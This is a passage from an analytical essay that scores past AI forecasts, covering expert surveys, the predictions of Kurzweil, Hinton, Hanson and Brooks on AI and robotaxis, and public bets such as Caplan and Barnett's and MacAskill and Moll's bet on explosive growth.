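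The scores are too rough to support much more than that. Levermore rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability that the survey had asked about, usually 10%, and he points out that this makes the researchers look worse than they were. He also calls his verdicts somewhat subjective. Changing the verdict on a single milestone with a 10% forecast would move the Brier score by (0.81 − 0.01)/32 = 0.025, which is about the difference between his two published scores.

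He also found that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Since then, the gap between progress in software and in robotics has widened, and AI has also advanced faster than expected in mathematics.

### How later surveys moved the dates

The 2019 survey asked about 18 of the same milestones, but Zhang and colleagues replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public". The new wording is stricter, because a milestone can be feasible before any lab has achieved and announced it. The change in wording could explain a later forecast date, but an earlier one must reflect a change in opinion.

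Thirteen of the 18 dates moved closer. In Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis, the date for a best-selling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, the date for the Putnam moved 29.3 years closer, and the date for research mathematics moved 11.9 years closer. They suggest that the rapid improvement in new language models between the two surveys may explain the change for novels. Six years before DeepSeek's result, the Putnam revision removed most of an error of more than twenty years, though the date for HLMI had barely changed.

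By the autumn of 2023 the researchers expected both the Putnam and the best-seller within ten years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares that round with the one in 2022 and finds that 21 of the 32 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later. On average the dates moved one year earlier, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Near dates have less room to move than distant ones, but the difference is still striking. After ChatGPT's release, the researchers' view of the distant goal had changed much more than their view of most of the steps toward it.

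The forecasts for a few milestones did change a lot. The typical forecast for a best-selling novel moved about six years closer in that one year. The one for working out the physical laws of a virtual world moved about three and a half years further away, to roughly 2035, compared with 2031 in the 2016 forecast. The forecasts for laundry, Lego and mathematical research hardly changed. Researchers in 2023 expected the mathematical research milestone in 22 years, or about 2045.

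A future date in the later surveys is poor evidence that a milestone was still unmet, because the organisers kept all 32 milestones on the list whether or not a machine had already met them. In 2022 and 2023 they still asked when AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series, and respondents on average put this in the future, even though Pluribus had come years earlier. Perhaps they didn't know about Pluribus, or thought that a tournament was harder.

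The organisers also added seven new milestones in 2023. One was to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. Researchers forecast that this would take 27 years, until 2050. According to Todd, the forecast in the December 2024 round was about 2054, so if anything the researchers had become more pessimistic. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result 21 months after that round.

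Portfolio reports that respondents in the same round forecast HLMI for 2042. If both dates were right, machines would do every task better than human workers for about twelve years before one of them solved a famous open problem. It seems unlikely that many researchers had a picture of the future in which both dates made sense, although the dates don't strictly contradict each other, since human mathematicians don't usually solve Millennium Prize problems either.

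### Are forecasts made in a boom always too early?

The 2016 survey took place in the middle of the deep learning boom, so its forecasts should have been too early if boom forecasts always are. Of the ten milestones in the table whose median forecast dates have passed, machines met at least six by those dates. An accurate forecaster would expect about five. If each milestone had only a one-in-five chance of arriving by its date, the probability of six or more successes would be below 1%.

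That calculation wrongly treats the ten milestones as independent. Whisper, GPT-4 and Codex account for four of the successes, and all three use the transformer design. If we count those four successes as one, there are three successes, three failures and one disputed result, *StarCraft II*. This is weaker evidence, but it is still about what we would expect if the forecasts were accurate, rather than if they consistently predicted milestones too soon.

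The researchers' largest errors were in mathematics, where machines reached milestones decades early, but part of this pattern comes from checking the 2016 forecasts in 2026. A forecast for 2050 can already have proved 24 years too late, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2050 has passed. A forecast for 2022 can so far be at most about five years too early. The big errors visible now are therefore bound to be cases where machines were faster than expected, even if the long-range forecasts as a whole turn out to be unbiased. Machines could still be late in writing a best-selling novel or in learning Go from a human-like amount of practice. Todd concludes roughly that more recent forecasts were too cautious, but the errors seen so far don't establish this for the 2016 survey.

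Hanson could reasonably reply that none of this affects his main claim, which is about predictions that machines will soon take most jobs. The researchers surveyed in 2016 made no such prediction. Their combined forecast gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it didn't arrive. They had given that outcome a 90% chance, and someone who had ruled out HLMI by 2025 would have given it 100%, so the outcome is almost no evidence about who was right. The people surveyed were also ordinary researchers answering a questionnaire in private. Founders and public enthusiasts, whose forecasts are the ones remembered from earlier booms, may well do worse.

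It is also unclear whether someone who predicts the milestones accurately will predict HLMI accurately. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between when researchers expected the milestones and when they expected HLMI. Levermore likewise says that people who are accurate on the short-term questions may not be accurate on the long-term ones.

The split between software and robots matters more for HLMI than the average error does, because HLMI arrives only when machines master the last task. A mathematical proof that comes thirty years earlier than forecast doesn't make up for a robot that still can't keep up with a shop assistant. If manual tasks remain the slowest to automate, researchers could have predicted most milestones far too late and still have predicted HLMI too early.

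## Dated predictions by named people

The forecasts that people quote years later mostly come from individuals who chose to publish a date, not from surveys. Several researchers have studied these predictions as a group.

### Collected predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, analysed 257 AI predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from the literature since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the median for a group of experts and the midpoint for a range. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. The most common predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, accounting for 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded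 that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

They also tested the joke that researchers predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The finding about experts was a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted with four groups:

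| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removes duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries, which leaves 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. The old line that AI is always twenty years away fits the predictions of AGI researchers and futurists better than those of the rest of the field, although these groups are very small.

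Some of the clustering may come from Armstrong's method. Under the midpoint rule, "within forty years" can become a prediction of twenty years. AI Impacts points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as fifty years apart, although the people saying them probably mean much the same thing.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler fault in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By 2011, six of the nine predictions have failed: three of the ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one thirty-year one. The failed predictions average 17 years and the whole set averages 20, even though each person always predicted the same number of years ahead. Short forecasts fail first, so failed forecasts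 should be shorter on average than the rest. If they aren't, the newer forecasts must differ from the older ones, which weakens the argument that people are repeating an old mistake.

AI Impacts compared forecasts made before and after 2000 and found that the predicted wait for AI was about the same in both groups. Six forecasts from before 1980 were more optimistic, all with waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years.

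Someone who thinks AI has a steady 3% chance of arriving each year will always put the even-odds date about 23 years ahead, whether she is forecasting in 1990 or 2020. Her forecasts are consistent, so a predicted date that keeps moving back doesn't prove that forecasters ignore the evidence, though people often treat it as proof. She should still say where the 3% came from, and Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprising number of predictors offered no model at all.

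Muehlhauser (2016) adds in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that the collection contains far fewer independent opinions than entries. About 70% of the forecasts came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

He also found from reading the originals that early forecasters were not all as rash as people remember. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected a period of perhaps 15 years in which people and computers would think together, but said it "may be 10 or 500". John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, gave a range of five to 500 years in 1977 and said the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". Ranges that wide are hard to call wrong, but also hard to plan around. Those who gave narrow dates for general AI, such as Good, who predicted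 1978, were wrong.

Public predictions also tend to be early. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later. On its wiki, it attributes this to two selection effects: optimists are more likely to become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It still guesses that AI predictions are "potentially fairly informative", though less reliable than many other kinds.

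### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has long predicted that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". Armstrong and Sotala used this as an example of a prediction that anyone can check as it stands. That is too generous, because the prediction leaves open who judges, how long the test lasts, and how often the machine has to win. Turing predicted in 1950 that machines would pass about 30% of the time by 2000.

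In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026), who is not an enthusiast for language models, reprints his January 2023 comment that the performance of ChatGPT and its relatives, though inconsistent, "pushes way past the old comparisons". If passing the Turing test takes only a short chat with an ordinary judge, Kurzweil's date was probably too late. If it takes hours of questioning by specialists, his prediction is still open. Kurzweil has a wager on that date with much more detailed rules.

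His other date, 2045, is the year he set for the "singularity", a profound and disruptive change in human capability, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He based this on estimates that by then $1,000 would buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains perform, and that the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.

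The hardware forecast can be checked in 2045, but it is disputed whether more computing power will produce the predicted abilities. Armstrong and Sotala object to the "Moore's law hence AI" type of argument, which dates AI by when computers reach some level of power, because it works only if AI requires no new insights. Computers could reach that level on schedule without bringing about the transformation, which could also happen earlier through better methods.

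### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". His reason, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), was that it was "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. Shorter quotations usually omit that he also allowed for ten years. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying five years "or 10 at most", while a commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* recalls him saying "it might be ten years" and puts the end of that period in November 2026.

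American radiology departments are short of staff. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, cites a record 1,208 residency places in diagnostic radiology in 2025 and an average income of $520,000 (Fortune puts it at $571,000). Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016.

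Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that machines would do the diagnosing, from his advice to stop training radiologists. Drawing on an essay by Deena Mousa, he explains why even the prediction came only partly true. Most diagnostic AI tools look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them in a day. Developers need new approval when they retrain a model. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty program can harm many patients. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time anyway.

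Hinton has since said, according to The Decoder, that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the speed but right about the direction.

In Hinton's defence, advice about training concerns whole careers. A doctor who wrote in The New Republic in 2024 had been a third-year college student when Hinton spoke and was still only in the second year of residency. Such a doctor will be working into the 2050s. Nobody knows what radiology will look like then, but Hinton said the outcome was obvious and gave a date for it.

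Gans compares radiologists to a miner's canary: their job looked especially exposed to AI, so its survival should make us more confident about other jobs. This reasoning holds for tools like those of 2016 to 2025, each built to find one thing. The job's survival is much weaker evidence about a system that could read any image, look up the patient's history and talk to the surgeon, because radiologists have not yet faced such a system.

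### What Frey and Osborne's 47% meant

In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in "high risk" occupations, meaning those with a probability above 0.7 of being automatable. They labelled 70 occupations by hand and trained a program on them, then used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability. They wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, but people quote their figure as a forecast that 47% of American jobs would disappear.

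The share of jobs at high risk is not the expected share of jobs that are automatable. If every occupation in a country had a 0.71 probability of being automatable, all of its jobs would be at high risk, but on average only 71% of them would be automatable. If the probability were 0.69 for every occupation, no jobs would be at high risk.

The first decade of Frey and Osborne's loose timescale of "a decade or two" ended in 2023. By then American employers had added roughly 20 million jobs. That growth refutes the popular reading but not the paper, because a job can be automatable while somebody is still doing it. This distinction also makes the paper hard to score, unlike Hinton's forecast, which was clear enough to be proved wrong. To decide whether technology *could* have replaced a given bookkeeper by 2023, a referee would have to judge what somebody might have built and at what cost.

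### Hanson's century

Robin Hanson said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably a century or more away. We can't confirm that forecast until 2119, but we can test his reasons for it sooner. Researchers he informally polled estimated that a typical subfield had come 5 to 10% of the way to human level in twenty years. At that pace, it should have covered another 2 to 3.5% between 2019 and 2026.

That is very hard to believe of programming, or of mathematics after DeepSeek's Putnam result. Hanson could point to other subfields, such as robotics. Brooks, who has built robots for decades, reported in January 2026 that progress on robot hands with jointed fingers had been very slow and that machine learning had not sped it up.

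Hanson calculated his forecast from the typical subfield, which no longer looks like a good guide. A long forecast could still hold despite fast progress in most subfields if human-level AI has to wait for the slowest one. The original answers were also weak because nobody in 2010 had a way to measure the remaining 90% of the progress needed, which no one had yet made.

### Self-driving cars

Carmakers made some of the boldest dated predictions of the 2010s. Elon Musk said in December 2015 that Tesla would have "complete autonomy in approximately two years". In April 2019 he promised over a million robotaxis the following year. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021, but it shut down its self-driving venture in 2022.

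Brooks keeps a chart of twenty such predictions, collected from major executives in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of them came true, even late.

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025. Brooks reports that it had about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October, ten years after his first promise, Musk said the Austin fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of the year, a target he missed. In November he said the fleet would double, which would have made about 60 cars.

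Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has done much better. By the end of 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in five American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks had also made dated predictions about this technology, so he too faced the question of whether it counts as "self-driving".

### Brooks's list

On 1 January 2018, in *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) predicted dates for developments in self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review the predictions every year until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. He started from the observation that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after it has been shown to work. Brooks had led MIT's AI laboratories for a decade and founded several robot companies, including iRobot (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

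He limited his predictions to three forms. "BY 2027" means the event will have happened by then. "NET 2027" means no earlier than 2027. "NIML", not in my lifetime, means not before 2050. He never changes the original text, and marks each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic once it has passed. In 2025 he added a verdict, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have happened but, in his view, isn't what people had promised.

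| Prediction, shortened | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, in a laboratory | No earlier than 2026 | No demonstration yet |
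| A robot that takes a parcel from the van to inside the front door, in use | No earlier than 2028 | Right, decided early |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Right, decided early |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo looks like this, but has human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Right, decided early |
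| Electric cars at 30% of US sales | No earlier than 2027 | Right, but far too optimistic |

He said in January 2026 that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though they had been a little too optimistic overall. For example, people called him a pessimist for predicting that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, but in 2025 their share was below 8.5%.

The January scorecard also has a section on what he nearly got wrong. At the end of 2017 Bitcoin was trading at about $13,000, which seemed insane to him, and he almost predicted when it would fall to $200. He left the prediction out because he knew nothing about cryptocurrency prices. The miss that surprised him most was the growth in flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, about which he had made no prediction. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his list and 582 times eight years later, an exception to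 his general rule that complicated hardware spreads slowly.

Brooks gives himself half a point on language models. He had predicted that the next big thing would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that somebody would already have published papers about it. The paper that introduced the transformer had come out in June 2017, but he had no idea what the next big thing would be. As late as January 2022, he thought that AI was "still back in phlogiston land", a reference to the imaginary substance that chemists once used to explain fire (quoted in *Rodney Brooks has been making predictions*, 2022). A year later, a month after ChatGPT came out, he expected things to go "even slower than I thought five years ago" (quoted in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*). In 2024 he warned of another AI winter.

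In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (summer 2026), Brooks dropped his long tables of predictions. He judged seven more predictions before their dates, which ran from 2026 to 2028. That left 19 open, five of them marked "not in my lifetime". To be fair to the industry, he also loosened his test for driverless taxis in 50 cities so that a service with remote human helpers would count. He still expected his prediction to hold, because Waymo planned to reach ten cities in 2026 and would have needed five times as many in 2027.

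### Where his scoring is open to challenge

Brooks scores his own predictions, and some of his scores are doubtful, most clearly the one on driverless taxis. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would exist in a major American city before 2032, "even in a restricted geographical area". In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", but he declined to mark himself wrong because remote staff help cars that get stuck.

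He has some reason to count Waymo's use of remote staff against it. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo explained that its cars sometimes request confirmation from a person at traffic lights that are out, and that a backlog of these requests had delayed them. But his prediction doesn't mention remote staff. Under the looser test he now uses for 50 cities, his 2032 date would be about seven years too late. To defend the date, he would then have to rely on the word "arbitrary", since he complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house, though most passengers would probably still consider that a taxi service.

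Brooks's prediction of a "next big thing" is doubtful in the other direction. He predicted something *beyond* deep learning, but language models are deep learning, and Brooks himself describes them as built from the same networks with many more layers. On a strict reading, the prediction stays open until the end of 2027.

He may have been too hard on himself about the conversational agent. In January 2026 he wrote that language models would need some kind of memory outside the text in front of them, but ChatGPT had been carrying information from earlier conversations into new ones for well over a year. It didn't remember the way a person does, but he had predicted only "long term context" and an absence of repeated patterns, with a date of 2025. In his rulings on both taxis and chatbots, he refuses to accept that a machine has done the task. This strictness helps his record when he predicted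 a late date and hurts it when he predicted an early one.

A bigger limitation is that for 32 of the 39 dates in his tables on cars and AI, Brooks predicts only that something won't happen before then. Such a prediction counts as right if the event comes a day after the date, forty years after it, or never. By Brooks's own rulings, someone who had written "not before 2050" beside every car and robot on the list would have done as well as he has so far. If Waymo counts as a driverless taxi service, that person would have done worse on taxis, because 2050 is later than Brooks's date of 2032. Brooks gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him.

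Still, "no earlier than" was an informative prediction in 2018. The executives in his chart had far more data about their own cars than he did, yet in all eighteen cases he was right and they were wrong. He also set a deadline for the next big thing and got the year right, so he was not simply pessimistic about everything.

Brooks's five newer predictions, for the decade from 2026 to 2035, will be harder to score. One is that the dexterity of robots in real use will "remain pathetic" compared with human hands, though he adds that it may also "improve markedly". Brooks runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he is least patient with the makers of walking ones, so it would be better if someone else judged this prediction in 2036.

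### Too early and too late

The predictions that were too early were mostly about when AI would be put to practical use. Executives gave dates for robotaxi fleets, Hinton gave one for the end of radiology as a profession, and Brooks hoped in 2018 for delivery robots that nobody had demonstrated by 2026. The people whose predictions were too late had mostly underestimated what machines could do with language and symbols. Language models surprised Brooks, the experts Hanson asked reported slow progress in their subfields, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 did not expect AI to master the Putnam mathematics competition until 2050. Levermore had already found this split between text and robotics in the 2016 survey.

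Armstrong and Sotala partly explain this by distinguishing progress by "grind", meaning a great deal of work and money, from progress by insight. They say people can forecast grind fairly well, as long as it isn't their own project. Insight is much harder to date. Self-driving looked like grind, but the people forecasting it were running the projects. The insight behind language models had already been published when Brooks made his list, and the later progress came largely from grind, on a scale that few people outside the laboratories expected anyone to fund.

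Tolerance for mistakes probably matters as well. A chatbot that gets one answer in twenty wrong is useful to somebody who can check it, but a taxi that gets one junction in twenty wrong is not a viable product. Waymo's engineers took far longer to remove the last rare failures than to produce a car that could drive on a good day. Brooks makes the related point that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming they all move together.

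Forecasts that are too early are also easier to prove wrong than forecasts that are too late. A forecast of robotaxis by 2020 fails if they haven't arrived when that year ends, but a forecast that human-level AI is a century away can be proven wrong before 2119 only if somebody builds it. Any list of famous failed predictions will therefore include many people who expected a technology too soon and few who expected it too late, whatever the true balance between them.

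## Bets, forecasting platforms and tournaments

A bettor has to settle in advance what counts as a crash, unlike someone who predicts one in an interview, because her opponent will want to fix a date and terms before risking any money. The odds also give some idea of what each side believes. If a bettor risks *a* dollars to win *b* dollars, she breaks even at a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Accepting the bet suggests that she thinks her chance of winning is higher than this and that her opponent thinks it is lower.

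### Five thousand dollars on a crash

Remmelt and Marcus (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, announced a bet of this kind in May 2025. (This Marcus is a trader, not the critic Gary Marcus.) If the AI market crashes by the end of 2026, Marcus pays Remmelt $25,000. If it doesn't, Remmelt pays Marcus $5,000. The break-even probability of a crash is therefore 5/(5 + 25), or 16.67%. A crash means that at least two of these three things happen:

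- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion;
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million;
- the chipmaker Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Remmelt put his chance of winning at about a quarter, which gave him an expected gain of 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500. Marcus put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, mostly because fraud or internal turmoil might bring down one of the companies, which gave Marcus an expected gain of $3,800. Within two weeks Remmelt had cut his estimate to one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250, but he kept to the bet.

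He also had a reason to accept poor odds. He treated the bet as a hedge and planned to spend any winnings on organising communities to resist the weakened AI companies. Money would have been worth more to him after a crash, so his stake is only a rough guide to how likely he thought a crash was.

Marcus has effectively won, though not formally. OpenAI took in about $13.1 billion in 2025, eight times the threshold. By March 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had already earned more than their full-year thresholds, so two of the three criteria could no longer be met, whatever happened to Nvidia. Marcus has asked for payment.

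Marcus's win is weak evidence about whether investors will lose confidence. He and Remmelt chose revenue because the companies' figures are public and easy to verify, but Remmelt thought a crash would most plausibly come in investment, while subscription revenue mostly held up. In that case the first two criteria would not be met, and he would lose the bet despite correctly predicting a crash. The slump in AI deals in 2022–23 was roughly this kind of crash. Remmelt also expected the crash by 2029, and the bet covers less than half of that period.

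One reader of the announcement liked the size of the stakes, and another asked what advantage they had over betting $50 against $250. The answer was that small bets let people signal confidence cheaply. But someone pointed out in a third comment that the stake matters only relative to the bettor's means, and Remmelt replied that his income was not high.

### Hanson's billion dollars

Robin Hanson, who argues that AI booms recur and that the forecasts made during them fail, made a bet with Alex Tabarrok, a fellow economist at George Mason University, about the present boom. According to Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language* (2020), Hanson bet that OpenAI's GPT line of language models would generate less than $1 billion in customer revenue before 2025. Metaculus opened the question on 22 August 2020, about two months after OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to customers.

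Hanson described the bet more loosely on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in November 2022. He recalled that it covered revenue from products like GPT-3 over "the next 10 years, I guess", and said that Metaculus gave each side about an even chance. The different deadline doesn't affect the outcome, because if the models had earned a total of $1 billion before 2025, they had also done so before any later date.

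Customers had paid OpenAI the $1 billion specified in the bet months before the deadline. OpenAI reported an annual revenue run rate of about $2 billion at the end of 2023 and $6 billion at the end of 2024. If revenue grew steadily between those dates, customers had paid $1 billion in 2024 alone by about the end of May, on top of substantial revenue in 2023. In October 2024 Metaculus showed a 1% chance that Hanson would win. The question closed at 0.1%, with 360 forecasters, and resolved against him. By then forecasters could learn the likely outcome from the news, so the even odds they gave in 2022 are a better test of their foresight.

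Hanson had called paying customers, in the interview, the most direct test of whether programs like GPT-3 were about to cause a big change. He also argued that investors who expected a revolution would already have bid up technology shares, whose prices had moved less in the previous ten years than in the dot-com boom. He added that $1 billion is tiny in the world economy, so people who were unsure whether the models would earn that much were hardly predicting a revolution.

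This last point limits what Tabarrok's win can show. A company can earn $1 billion, or many times that, without changing how fast machines displace workers, and investors can still overpay for a profitable technology. But Hanson did lose one of his reasons for thinking that the present boom resembled the earlier ones. He had named a test to separate a useful product from an impressive demonstration, and the product passed it in under four years.

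### Matthew Barnett on both sides

Barnett, who has worked as a researcher at Epoch AI, bet first against people who expected AGI very soon and then against someone who thought AI was overrated. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would happen by 1 January 2026. A prediction market question, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, reproduces part of the list. The milestones included a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects; a training run that used more than 10³⁰ calculations or hardware worth $1 billion; 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad; and a robot that could put away the dishes.

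Barnett conceded in 2023, less than a year after making the bet. He didn't think he had lost yet, because GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU but the terms required 80% on each subject. But he thought he would probably lose, and that if he won it would be on a technicality, which didn't interest him. He paid his two opponents, and Besiroglu later paid as well. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to reverse the decision if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor", since he would have preferred AGI to be further off.

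The concession looks right in hindsight. Language models passed 90% on MATH in 2024 and reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025, which would probably have settled the bet.

The terms were also worse for Barnett than they looked. If a list has seven independent milestones with a 25% chance each, two or more of them will happen more than half the time. If the milestones either all happen or all fail to happen, the chance of getting two or more is only 25%. AI benchmarks are somewhere between these two cases. Someone who bets on a list is therefore also betting on how correlated its milestones are, and few people have a clear opinion about that.

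The writer Freddie deBoer accepted a similar handicap when he offered to bet that the economy would stay normal until February 2029. He wins only if all his conditions hold, including that no occupational category loses half its jobs. The economist Arnold Kling objects that a tiny category might lose half its jobs for reasons specific to it, but in *AI and the Economy* he still gives deBoer about a 60% chance. Requiring many conditions lowers the chance of winning even when each is likely to hold. If there were ten independent conditions, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all of them held would be 0.95¹⁰, which is also about 60%.

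Barnett's second bet was with Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist. ChatGPT had got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm. Caplan gives the terms, agreed in January 2023, in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each, and Caplan will grade them as he would a student's. If it gets an A or A− on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500; otherwise Barnett owes Caplan the same. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok if he thinks an exam or grade is unfair. Barnett paid his $500 in advance, on terms meant to compensate him for inflation.

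Caplan's reasoning was close to Hanson's. He wrote that new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him more like mass hysteria than a sensible reaction. A few months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest mark in the class. By July, Caplan admitted in *Explosive Growth Bet* that Barnett seemed likely to beat him, with more than five years left in their bet.

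One reader had warned Caplan that a person who always predicts failure will be right 95% of the time but will miss every transformative technology until nobody can ignore it. That 95% base rate was also for the wrong event. Even if 95% of technologies disappoint the people who hype them, that is weak evidence about whether a program that already gets a D will get an A within six years. But Caplan could reply, as another reader did, that an exam grade is weak evidence of performance in a job.

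### Bets on explosive growth

Some bets have been about the size of the economy rather than exams. In August 2026, Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. At a typical 2% a year, that much growth takes about seven years. MacAskill's side would break even on average if its probability of winning were 60/300, or 20%.

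The bettors set detailed terms. They compare each quarter with the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. The population figure must count only human beings, even if official statistics come to include AI systems. Later revisions of the data can't change the bet's outcome, and if a quarter's growth falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the third official estimate.

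They couldn't make a dollar equally valuable in both futures. If growth is explosive, people will be richer and an extra dollar may matter less to them. Suppose it is worth half as much. MacAskill's side then breaks even when p × 4 × ½ = 1 − p, so at a probability p of one in three. His side would need to believe in explosive growth much more strongly than the odds suggest, and Moll's side could profitably accept the bet while giving it a 30% chance. (Moll would pay his losses to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might matter more in that future.)

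Caplan and Barnett had faced the same problem in July 2023. They count their stakes in shares of the S&P 500 index because, as Caplan notes, $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. Barnett wins $2,000 worth of shares if gross world product exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043, and otherwise loses $500 worth, so this bet also breaks even at a probability of 20%. In October 2024, Metaculus showed an 88% chance that Caplan would win.

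Caplan expects physical and especially political bottlenecks to prevent such growth. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when builders wait a decade for permits. That is a reasonable question, but the bet requires growth of only 30%. Barnett replies that an AI workforce could grow very quickly because developers can copy AI workers far faster than people can raise children.

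Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, also covers disaster. Caplan will pay $5,000 against Karnofsky's $1,000 if, by the end of 2044, world output has been at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level. Quadrupling in twenty years takes growth of about 7% a year, so Karnofsky could win without any year of explosive growth. Caplan will decide whether output has changed that much, and he admits that this makes him the judge of his own bet.

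None of these bets has produced evidence about growth yet. So far they are useful mainly for their terms, which specify exactly what would count as being wrong. The odds are less informative, because both sides would have accepted any odds between their beliefs, and people who care enough to bet in public are not a random sample of informed people.

### What Metaculus asks

A forecasting platform collects probabilities from anyone who wants to take part, and keeps them up to date. Metaculus, which rewards accuracy mostly with points, has two long-running questions on general AI. The easier one is about the first "weakly general AI" system. It uses the four tests described earlier, one of which is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder one, about the first "general AI" system, requires a single system that can:

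- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can use text, images and audio;
- assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, with suitable robot hardware;
- score at least 75% on every task in MMLU and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

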